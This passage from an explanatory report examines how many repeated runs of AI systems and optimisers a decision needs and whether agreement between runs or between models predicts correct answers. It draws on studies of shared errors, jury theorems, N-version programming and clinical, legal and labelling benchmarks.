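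Both figures are correctly calculated. AC1 doesn't drop simply because most cases have the same answer, while kappa measures how well the raters pick out the exceptions. Kappa is therefore more useful for screening medical records, where the aim is to find the exceptions. Either way, a report should name the coefficient and give the raw agreement and the share of each answer, so that readers can calculate the other coefficients. Common labels for ranges of kappa, such as "substantial agreement", are no substitute for these figures.

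### Being right every time

When the right answers are known, a team can count a case as a success only if every run gets it right. This measures both consistency and correctness, and is much stricter than average accuracy. If each run is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, ten runs will all be right only 74% of the time.

Google DeepMind released a test of this kind in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On the strictest measure, a model passes a family only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and repeated attempts.

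The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and they solved every question family at least once over repeated attempts. But on the strictest measure, which required success every time, they passed 85.8% of families on average. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

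One successful attempt is enough in a search where a reliable score can identify it, but a company that lets a model answer customers unsupervised needs every attempt to succeed.

The exam probably overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues removed any starting question that all five models answered correctly in all four attempts. The exam also varies the questions, so it tests more than repetition on identical inputs. A team cannot use this kind of measure for a decision like where to site the clinics, because no one knows the right answer in advance.

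### How many runs a judgement needs

The clinic planner's modal share of 0.70 is an estimate from ten runs. Over thousands of runs, the share choosing A, B and D might settle at a rather different figure. A *95% confidence interval* is a range for that long-run share, calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time.

Noori, Valiante and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*, use the Agresti–Coull interval, which works reasonably well for small numbers of runs. If *k* of *n* runs give the recommendation, the method adds roughly two imaginary runs on each side, for and against. With *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the adjusted share is

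*q* = (*k* + *z*<sup>2</sup>/2) / (*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>)

and the interval is

*q* ± *z* × √(*q*(1 − *q*) / (*n* + *z*<sup>2</sup>))

For seven runs out of ten, *q* is 8.92/13.84 = 0.644 and the margin is 0.252, so the interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.90. The planner may recommend A, B and D as often as nine times in ten, or less than half the time. The same interval applies to site D, which appeared in the same seven plans, so its place in Marxan's "mostly" band would be very uncertain.

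Narrower intervals require more runs. To guarantee a margin of *e* whatever the true share is, the team needs at least (*z*/2*e*)<sup>2</sup> − *z*<sup>2</sup> runs.

| Largest acceptable margin | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | 21 |
| 10 points | 93 |
| 5 points | 381 |
| 3 points | 1,064 |
| 1 point | about 9,600 |

Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many runs, and few decisions justify the runs needed to estimate the modal share precisely. The adjudicator usually wants to know whether the system ever recommends anything other than its most common answer, and how often.

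If a system's long-run dissent rate is *d*, meaning the share of runs that would not give the leading recommendation, the chance of seeing no dissent in *n* runs is (1 − *d*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When all *n* runs agree, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *d* gives the highest dissent rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For more than about 20 runs, 3/*n* is close enough and easy to calculate mentally.

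| Runs, all in agreement | Dissent rate could still be | Chance of this result if the true rate is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 51% |
| 5 | 45% | 33% |
| 10 | 26% | 11% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 59 | 5% | less than 0.001% |

The last column shows why small checks are easy to pass. A system that gives its leading answer with probability 0.8 will give a different answer one time in five, yet five runs will all produce the leading answer about a third of the time, and three runs will do so slightly more than half the time. Five runs can expose a system that changes its answer constantly, but five matching answers are weak evidence that a system is consistent.

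The most common answer across a set of runs can depend on chance. If a system gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, the less likely answer will win a vote among five runs 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 runs 15% of the time. Huang and Lee used the most common of ten answers in their main analysis and warn that repeating the ten runs could change it.

All these calculations assume that each run is a separate draw from an unchanging system, so stored answers and silent model updates seriously distort the results.

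### How many runs a search needs

For a search, the calculation starts from the earlier formula for at least one success in *n* runs, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to a chosen confidence *c* and solving for *n* gives the number of runs needed:

*n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*)

The result has to be rounded up. If a run finds the best plan 30% of the time and the team wants to be 99% sure of finding it, *n* is 12.9, so the team needs 13 runs.

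The zero-dissent table comes from the same equation, with a dissenting run in place of a successful one. To be 95% sure of seeing at least one dissent when the true dissent rate is 5%, a team needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.95) = 58.4 runs, which rounds up to 59.

In the formula, success means reaching a target score. Noori and colleagues allow the target to be the best possible score, the best anyone has found, or a score within a chosen distance of the best. The best possible score is often unknown. If a team instead counts a run as successful when it matches the best score so far, 30% of its runs may succeed even though none has come near the best possible score. The formula would then give the number of runs needed to find a mediocre plan again with 99% confidence.

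The chance *p* also has to be estimated from earlier runs, and small errors in it can greatly change the number of runs needed. Suppose three of ten trial runs succeeded. The observed rate gives 13 runs for 99% confidence, but the Agresti–Coull interval for *p* runs from 0.10 to 0.61, so the number needed could be anywhere from 5 to 43. A cautious team would use the lower end of the interval and run the search 43 times if it can.

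A team can also choose how long each run should be. The total time is the length of each run multiplied by the number of runs needed. Suppose a one-minute run succeeds 10% of the time and a ten-minute run succeeds 30% of the time. For a 99% chance of at least one success, the short runs take 44 minutes in total and the long ones take 130, so it is better to restart early. If the ten-minute run succeeded 90% of the time, two runs would be enough, and the longer runs would be better because they would take only 20 minutes in total. Noori and colleagues point out that restarting often helps when an optimiser has no efficient way to escape a *local minimum*, a plan that no small change can improve although better plans exist elsewhere.

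Comparing two optimisers takes more runs than many people expect. Noori and colleagues simulated pairs of optimisers whose true success rates differed by five percentage points, and repeated each comparison 1,000 times.

| True success rates | Better one ranked first after 100 runs each | After 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 25% and 20% | 76.4% | 99.7% |
| 50% and 45% | 71.7% | 98.2% |
| 75% and 70% | 79.0% | 99.1% |
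| 99% and 94% | 96.7% | 100% |

With 100 runs each, the experiment failed to identify the better optimiser about a quarter of the time in the first three cases. The two optimisers' confidence intervals overlapped in about 97% of these comparisons, so experimenters who checked them would have seen that the results were uncertain. On these figures, anyone who tunes an optimiser's settings by trying each version ten times and keeping the winner is largely choosing at random unless the differences are big.

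### When to stop

The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs in advance, but even one early look at the results can undermine it. Suppose each run is equally likely to recommend either of two plans, and a team will rely on the leading plan if at least 80% of the runs recommend it. With exactly ten runs, chance will produce such a majority 11% of the time. If the team also looks after five runs, and stops there if at least four agree, it will rely on one of the plans 39% of the time.

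A team can stop early once the remaining runs cannot change the outcome. Under the nine-out-of-ten rule that Pinhanez and colleagues used, a set of ten runs fails once two of them differ from the rest, so a team that needs only the verdict could stop there. For a majority among five runs choosing between two answers, it can stop when one answer has three votes. If the leading answer has a probability of 0.8, this takes 3.6 runs on average and always gives the same winner as all five would. Stopping early biases the estimate of the modal share, however, so a team that wants that figure should complete all its runs.

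Another approach is to continue until the estimate is precise enough. Noori and colleagues propose one such procedure for optimisers:

1. Run the optimiser an initial number of times, enough for at least one success.
2. Estimate the success rate *p*, and from it the number of runs needed to bring the relative error in the restart formula's answer below a chosen limit.
3. Make up the difference with further runs, and estimate *p* again from all of them.
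4. Repeat until the number of runs completed is at least the number required.

In their simulations, which started with 100 runs and aimed for an error of at most 10%, the procedure needed a few hundred runs when *p* was 0.9 and about 5,000 when it was 0.1. The simplest version often missed its target at high success rates because it relied on an approximation that is most accurate when *p* is small. Solving the full inequality numerically corrected this in most cases. The rule stops the runs once the estimate is precise enough, so a team cannot use it to keep running until it gets the answer it prefers. But thousands of runs make sense only for a fast optimiser that an organisation will use many times.

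### More runs or more cases

A team that wants to know how consistent a system is in general has to test many cases, because repeated runs on one case reveal little about the others. Suppose a screening model always gives the same answer on 90% of records and picks between two answers at random on the other 10%. If the team tests ten records chosen at random, there is a 35% chance that none of them is an inconsistent one, and the model will then look perfectly consistent no matter how many times the team runs each record. With 50 records, that chance falls to 0.5%.

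The budget is usually limited, so more runs per record mean fewer records. For the same imaginary model, average pairwise agreement is 95%. With a budget of 1,000 runs, a team could test 100 records ten times each and estimate this figure to within about three percentage points, or test 500 records twice each and estimate it to within about two. Each record needs at least two runs, because a single run cannot reveal disagreement. However, two runs per record would not reliably identify which records are unstable, since a record whose answer is effectively a coin flip gives the same answer twice half the time.

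What counts as a separate case depends on the claim. Sharma and colleagues collected 7,615 decisions in each set of five runs, but these came from 1,523 records, all from one literature review. The records are plenty of evidence about how the model screens that review, but they are closer to a single case for predicting how it would behave on a review of another disease with different inclusion criteria.

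Humanity's First Exam has a similar structure, since the four variants of a question are not independent. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind calculates its margins of error by resampling whole families of variants 10,000 times. Treating the 544 questions as independent would probably have made the results look more precise than they are.

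The clinic agency has only one decision to make, so the planner's average consistency on other problems matters less, and any extra runs should use the same inputs. With 93 runs instead of ten, the staff would know to within ten percentage points how often the planner recommends A, B and D.

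## Why runs of the same system repeat the same mistakes

Even 93 runs of the clinic planner would use the same population forecast and the same formula for scoring plans. If the forecast leaves out a new housing estate, so does every run. A *shared error* is a mistake that several runs make because of a common cause, and adding more runs will not expose it.

In an optimiser, runs may repeat a mistake because they share a scoring formula. If the people using Marxan forget to enter a rare orchid as a conservation target, the formula doesn't penalise plans that leave out the orchid's only habitat. Every run could then recommend such a plan and give it an excellent score.

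Predictive models that differ only in their random seeds learn from the same records. If doctors often failed to record heart attacks in women, for example, every retrained model would learn from data with that gap. Runs of a language model have even more in common, since they use the same weights and prompt.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher. In 1785 he considered a group that chooses between two options by majority vote, where one option is correct. His theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, and that *p* is above one half. It also assumes independence, which means that learning that one voter is wrong gives no information about whether another is. For an odd number of voters *N*, the probability that the majority is right is then

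Σ<sub>*k* > *N*/2</sub> C(*N*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*−*k*</sup>

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *N*. This probability rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

Voters who never influence one another can still fail to be independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. If a witness lies convincingly, many jurors will be wrong together even if they vote in secret, because they all heard the same testimony. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that in courtrooms and many expert panels, votes depend on the truth only through a shared body of evidence. Adding jurors would show more clearly what the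 evidence suggests to people like them, but if the evidence is misleading, a larger jury will be misled more predictably. This model describes a repeated-run check well, because the runs have identical inputs by design.

Within a single trial, jurors who have all heard the same lie may still vote independently of each other. But the theorem also assumes that each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and this may not hold in trials with a convincing liar, even for people who judge most trials correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theorem's two assumptions almost never hold together in realistic decisions.

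### Independent on each case, correlated across cases

The same thing happens with AI systems. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of two kinds of yes-or-no questions. Each run is right 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on misleading ones, so its average accuracy is 60%, the same as the jurors' above. On any particular question, the runs are independent. But if a run gets a question wrong and we don't know which kind it was, it was probably misleading, so a second run on the same question will be wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% for a question chosen at random.

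A vote among many runs settles on the model's most common answer, which here is right for ordinary questions and wrong for misleading ones. A vote among 101 runs is therefore right about 50% of the time, compared with 60% for a single run and the 98% that Condorcet's formula predicts for the vote.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), Fortuna and Bertalanič show that, in general, as runs are added, the accuracy of a vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. They also tested 13 language models with up to 30 runs each. On school mathematics problems, a single run was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 runs was right 54.4% of the time, but voting was barely more accurate than a single run. The prompt asked for the answer before any working, which probably lowered the models' accuracy.

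Voting can still help a great deal when the wrong answers vary, as it did for the small model in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*. The right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes if the other runs are spread across many wrong answers.

### The effective number of runs

The *effective number of runs* is the number of independent runs that would provide as much information as the correlated runs. It is easiest to calculate when each run produces a number and the team averages the results.

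Suppose the errors of *N* runs all have variance σ<sup>2</sup>, and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ<sup>2</sup>, divided by *N*<sup>2</sup>:

[*N*σ<sup>2</sup> + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ<sup>2</sup>] / *N*<sup>2</sup> = σ<sup>2</sup>[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

The average of *M* fully independent runs would have variance σ<sup>2</sup>/*M*. Setting the two equal and solving for *M* gives the effective number:

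*N*<sub>eff</sub> = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have used this correction since the 1960s, because people in the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. The effective number of runs equals *N* if ρ is zero, but if ρ is positive it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many runs the team adds.

| Correlation between errors | 5 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
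| 0 | 5 | 10 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič measured this correlation in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (November 2026). They used Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Fifteen models answered 529 problems about 350 times each. The researchers measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1. They split each error into a part shared by all of the model's answers to that problem and a part specific to that answer.

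For the median model, the error shared across its answers accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors. A second estimate, based on how much the averages of groups of answers varied, put the correlation between errors (ρ) at 0.922. At that correlation, 30 answers from one model provide only as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.922) = 1.08 independent answers.

Averaging 30 answers reduced the median model's error by 1.7%, and no model's error fell by more than 5.4%. If the answers had scattered evenly around the truth, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. Averaging helped so little because most of the error was the same in every answer. The runs were not influencing one another, since their errors were almost uncorrelated once the researchers subtracted the part common to each problem and batch of runs.

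In four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the spread of the answers but changed the error of the average by about 1% at most. When runs in groups of five were given each other's answers to revise, two rounds of revision reduced the spread by 93% but left the common error practically unchanged. Someone looking only at the final answers would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have taken it for a sign of accuracy. This is a good reason to hide each run's answers from the others.

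The tests covered fairly small models with their reasoning modes switched off, so the figure of 1.08 may not apply to the strongest current systems. The figure also depends on the questions. In a small set about the number of objects in a container, the shared part of the error was smaller, and averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7%. Mistakes in the answer key could look like shared errors, but removing the 5.5% of problems with suspect answers made little difference.

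The formula describes averages and is only a rough guide to votes. In the earlier example with ordinary and misleading questions, the correlation between correct answers is 0.375, so the effective number of independent runs approaches 2.7 as the number of runs grows. The vote still did worse than a single run.

The clinic staff cannot calculate an effective number from their ten runs, because ρ measures how errors coincide across many cases with known answers. The confidence interval for their modal share needs no correction for ρ, because it estimates how often the planner gives a certain recommendation, and the ten runs are independent draws for that purpose. The correction is needed only when someone treats the runs as ten separate opinions about where the clinics should go.

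### When wrong answers coincide

Many current language models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This generally makes them more accurate, but it might also lead more of their runs to the same wrong answer. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one cannot show whether it does, because the two usually also differ in their training.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by testing two sizes of the Qwen3 model, whose reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Each size answered 1,171 problems from five test sets eight times with reasoning on and eight times with it off. Four other models, included for comparison, brought the total to 74,944 answers.

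Its main measure, the *collision index*, is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If *n* of the runs are wrong, and *n*<sub>*a*</sub> of those give the particular wrong answer *a*, the index for that problem is

Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *n*<sub>*a*</sub>(*n*<sub>*a*</sub> − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

If five of eight runs are wrong, with three giving 12 and two giving 15, the index is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.4. It would be 1 if all five gave the same answer and 0 if all five differed.

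On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, turning on reasoning raised the average index from 0.379 to 0.509 for the smaller model and from 0.297 to 0.487 for the larger one. The index rose on all five test sets at both sizes. Since reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems that each version got wrong at least twice. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

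Reasoning also made wrong answers much rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%, averaged over the test sets and both sizes. Whether wrong answers coincide affects the vote only on these problems, because when most answers are right, the vote is right anyway. So reasoning made voting less useful on these problems but also left fewer of them, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH-500, a vote among eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors of a single answer, whether or not the models reasoned.

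A single recommendation from a reasoning model is less likely to be wrong, but if it is, other runs are less likely to reveal the mistake to an adjudicator by disagreeing. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test set was reliably better than a plain vote.

Why do wrong runs agree so often? Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested whether a fixed tendency towards certain answers is enough to explain it. They used public data in which GPT-4.1 had answered each question in several sets of 50 runs. When the most common answer in a set was wrong, they:

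1. used the other sets to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong answer to that question;
2. simulated independent runs with those probabilities;
3. compared the agreement in simulated sets that reached a wrong consensus with the agreement in the real ones.

The simulated runs reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on multiple-choice science questions, and 59% to 78% on competition mathematics with open answers. Differences between the sets may explain the rest, since a simulation that let the probabilities vary from set to set more than accounted for it. In a separate experiment with five open-weight models and one fixed procedure, the simple simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement. The GPT-4.1 data came from different procedures, so it isn't clear how much of the contrast comes from the models.

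Most of the agreement among wrong runs is what we would expect from independent runs. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 80% of the time, independent runs will mostly give that answer. Isolating the runs more carefully would not prevent the repeated mistake, but changing something they have in common might.

### Whether different systems help

An obvious response is to use several systems built by different people. Software engineers tried this decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and a vote among the programs decides the output. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently of one another.

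In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two US universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

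Each program was very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For instance, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points on a straight line can be in two different orders relative to the point where the program measured the angle. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. They did not think the specification was to blame.

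The experiment used one fairly short program written by students. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it never works. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and found that minor differences in how the programmers worked would probably do little to prevent shared failures.

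Language models from different developers also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

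Models from the same developer shared more errors. But accurate models also tended to share errors with each other, even when they had different developers and basic designs. This makes it risky to use one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, less accurate models appeared better than they were, because some of their wrong answers matched wrong answers in the key.

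*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows how repeated mistakes affect a vote. The study gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice legal questions.

| Way of answering | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of the 15 models | 0.843 |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one model correct | 0.984 |

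The vote scored almost ten percentage points higher than the average model, but four models scored higher than the vote. The last row shows how often at least one model chose the right answer, though with 15 models and four options, some of those answers must have been lucky guesses. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of these shared errors came from the questions. Two of the hardest asked about a government resolution whose text was not in the prompt. All 15 models missed one of them, and 14 missed the other. Models also tended to miss questions where the right choice was "none of the above" or "both". A sixteenth model would probably have made many of the same mistakes, but supplying the resolution's text might have helped all 15.

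The problem also affects recommendations. In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily calls on 24 large US stocks from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three models from different developers. When all three made a call on the same stock in a calm market, they unanimously recommended buying 97% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so by the formula above the three models were worth 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for equally accurate independent voters. The sample was small and mostly technology stocks, which tend to rise and fall together, so the correlation could well be lower elsewhere.

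### What diversity still buys

Using several models brings a modest gain. In the November study of Fermi problems, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 answers from different models would be equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.08 for 30 answers from one model. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average error for groups of answers from each model alone.

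The choice of models matters more than their variety. The same study evaluated 4,928 combinations of two to five models. Nearly all did better than their members' average, but none was significantly better than repeated answers from the most accurate model. If a team knows which model is best for its task, adding weaker ones to a vote may make the result worse, but if it doesn't know, a vote protects it from picking a bad one. In the Colombian test, a model chosen at random would have done worse than the vote 11 times out of 15.

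Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why variety adds so little. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, and their errors have correlation ρ. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

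If two checkers each miss 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will miss the same 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Switching to a more varied pair with a correlation of 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%. But if each checker's error rate falls to 15% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both will miss the same 6.8%. In this example, a moderate gain in accuracy reduces shared misses more than the gain in variety does.

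Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of 15 language models to tell true claims from false ones. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

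A second model can still expose mistakes that the first would repeat in every run, as long as the two models' errors differ. Instead of having the models vote, a team can keep the more accurate model's recommendation and have a person review the cases where the other disagrees.

Some shared errors can be detected even when the models agree and nobody knows the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues presented each claim together with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one error. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, this test detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in their written answers. It misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

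## How well agreement predicts a correct recommendation

Researchers test how well agreement predicts correctness by using cases with known answers. In the studies below, unanimous answers were correct more often than those that varied between runs, but about half of the wrong answers, and sometimes more, were unanimous or nearly unanimous.

### Unanimously right and unanimously wrong

*CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that audit hospital records. In each case, the system searches a real patient's record to answer a question, such as whether sudden kidney damage followed a CT scan within 48 hours. It gives one of four verdicts: yes, no, not enough data, or medically ambiguous. Five systems each ran the same 148 cases three times.

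| System | Right all three times | Same wrong verdict all three times | Verdicts differed | Share right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.2% | 15.5% | 20.3% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.8% | 15.5% | 23.6% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.5% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% | 20.9% | 31.1% | 70% |

A single run was right 61% to 73% of the time, depending on the system, and unanimous verdicts were right 6 to 11 percentage points more often. When verdicts differed between runs, a single run was right only 36% to 50% of the time. Still, three in ten of GPT-5.6 Luna's unanimous verdicts were wrong. Across the five systems, 48% to 64% of all wrong verdicts came from cases where the system gave the same wrong verdict on every run.

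In an unusually large share of the 148 cases, the record cannot settle the question. Every system was least dependable on one of the two kinds of unsettled case, so they would all probably do better on an ordinary mix. But the table may miss some unanimous errors. The reference verdicts came mostly from a vote among Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which worked from detailed marking criteria, and clinicians checked only a sample. If all three models misread a record in the same way, their mistake became the reference verdict.

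One case shows how widely systems can share an error. A patient with liver disease had fluid in the abdomen that nobody had tested for infection, so the right verdict was that there was not enough data. Of 16 systems that each reviewed the case once, 12 answered yes and one answered no, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%. Seven of them asserted, without a test result, that there was no infection.

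### How far unanimity should raise confidence

An adjudicator can use Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions to calculate how much unanimity should change their confidence. GPT-4o labelled the questions by topic in eight configurations. Some left out the worked examples, for instance, and others asked for reasoning first or named the historical period. Yorke compared the labels with those human coders had assigned for the Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks what politicians pay attention to.

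The eight configurations had similar accuracy, from 68.2% to 70.3%. All eight gave the same label on 908 of the 1,199 questions that every configuration labeled, but that label differed from the human one on 191 of the 908. The default configuration matched the human label on 69.6% of all questions, or about 835. The remaining figures in the table can be calculated from these by subtraction.

| Questions | Default label matched the human label | Did not match | Share matched |
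|---|---|---|---|
| All eight configurations agreed | 717 | 191 | 79.0% |
| Configurations disagreed | 118 | 173 | 40.5% |
| All questions | 835 | 364 | 69.6% |

Across all questions, the odds that a label matched were 835 to 364, or 2.3 to 1. For unanimous questions they were 717 to 191, or 3.8 to 1, so unanimity multiplied the odds by about 1.6. Disagreement shifted the odds more, dividing them by about 3.4.

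The same factor comes from comparing how often the system agrees when it is right and when it is wrong:

factor = (share of right answers that are unanimous) / (share of wrong answers that are unanimous)

Unanimity multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers that are unanimous divided by the share of wrong answers that are unanimous. Here that ratio is (717/835)/(191/364) = 0.859/0.525, or about 1.6. Because the share of right answers that are unanimous cannot exceed 1, unanimity can at most double the odds if half of a system's wrong answers are unanimous, regardless of the number of runs.

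Repeating the default configuration would have added even less, since only 65 of the 1,200 labels changed in Yorke's five unchanged runs. Suppose the repeats were as accurate as the original run and all 65 unstable labels were wrong every time. The 1,135 stable labels would then include all of the roughly 835 matches, so about 74% of them would be correct. Five unchanged runs could not have done better than this as a filter, and it multiplies the odds of a correct label by only 1.2. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the unstable labels must have been right in some runs.

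Excluding the disputed questions raised the reported accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0% without correcting any labels. It also changed the mix of topics, removing half of the questions about public lands, for example. The higher figure therefore applies to a different and easier set of questions. Anyone who reports accuracy on agreed cases should also report which cases they excluded.

### When the reference is wrong

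The human labels used as the reference can be mistaken or debatable. In one question, an MP asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge that was short of money. The human coders and five configurations filed it under law and crime, while the other three configurations chose social welfare. Both labels are reasonable. Some of the 191 unanimous mismatches may likewise be human errors or matters of opinion, which would make unanimity more informative than it looks. The model and the coders may also have made some of the same mistakes, which would make it less informative than it looks.

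*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) found several such problems in a set of 100 trivia questions. The researchers gave the questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, scored the answers automatically, then inspected every answer marked wrong and found that seven were right. In one case, the reference listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who had won eight. They also dropped a question about the origin of French fries because the answer is disputed. When a reference is wrong, a model that gives the right answer on every run is scored as consistently wrong.

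After the corrections, DeepSeek Flash had nine wrong answers out of 99 and Claude Sonnet 5 had eight. Each model then answered every question three more times. DeepSeek repeated its mistake all three times on four of the nine questions it had got wrong, and Claude did so on two of its eight.

The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement between runs did. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, DeepSeek's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 96% of the time, compared with 77% for agreement (ties count as half). For Claude, the figures were 94% and 79%. But rewording the request for a confidence figure moved 4% to 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. The study had only 17 errors in total, too few to establish which signal is better in general.

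### Harder questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed a much larger set of runs. As a course assignment, 53 participants put difficult questions to three sizes of GPT-4.1, 50 times per question, which produced 265,000 answers. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

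For each set of 50 answers, Ding recorded the share that gave the most common answer and whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, where 0 means no relationship and higher values mean a closer one. Agreement predicted correctness to some extent in every combination, but never well enough to be a dependable measure of confidence by itself.

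The largest model, GPT-4.1, was the most consistent, but its agreement was the least informative about whether an answer was correct. On GPQA, it had an average modal share of 0.89, compared with 0.82 for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but it was right slightly less often (48% against 52%). In 77% of GPT-4.1's results, at least 40 of the 50 answers agreed. Accepting only those high-agreement answers would have lowered the error rate only from 52% to 48%. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

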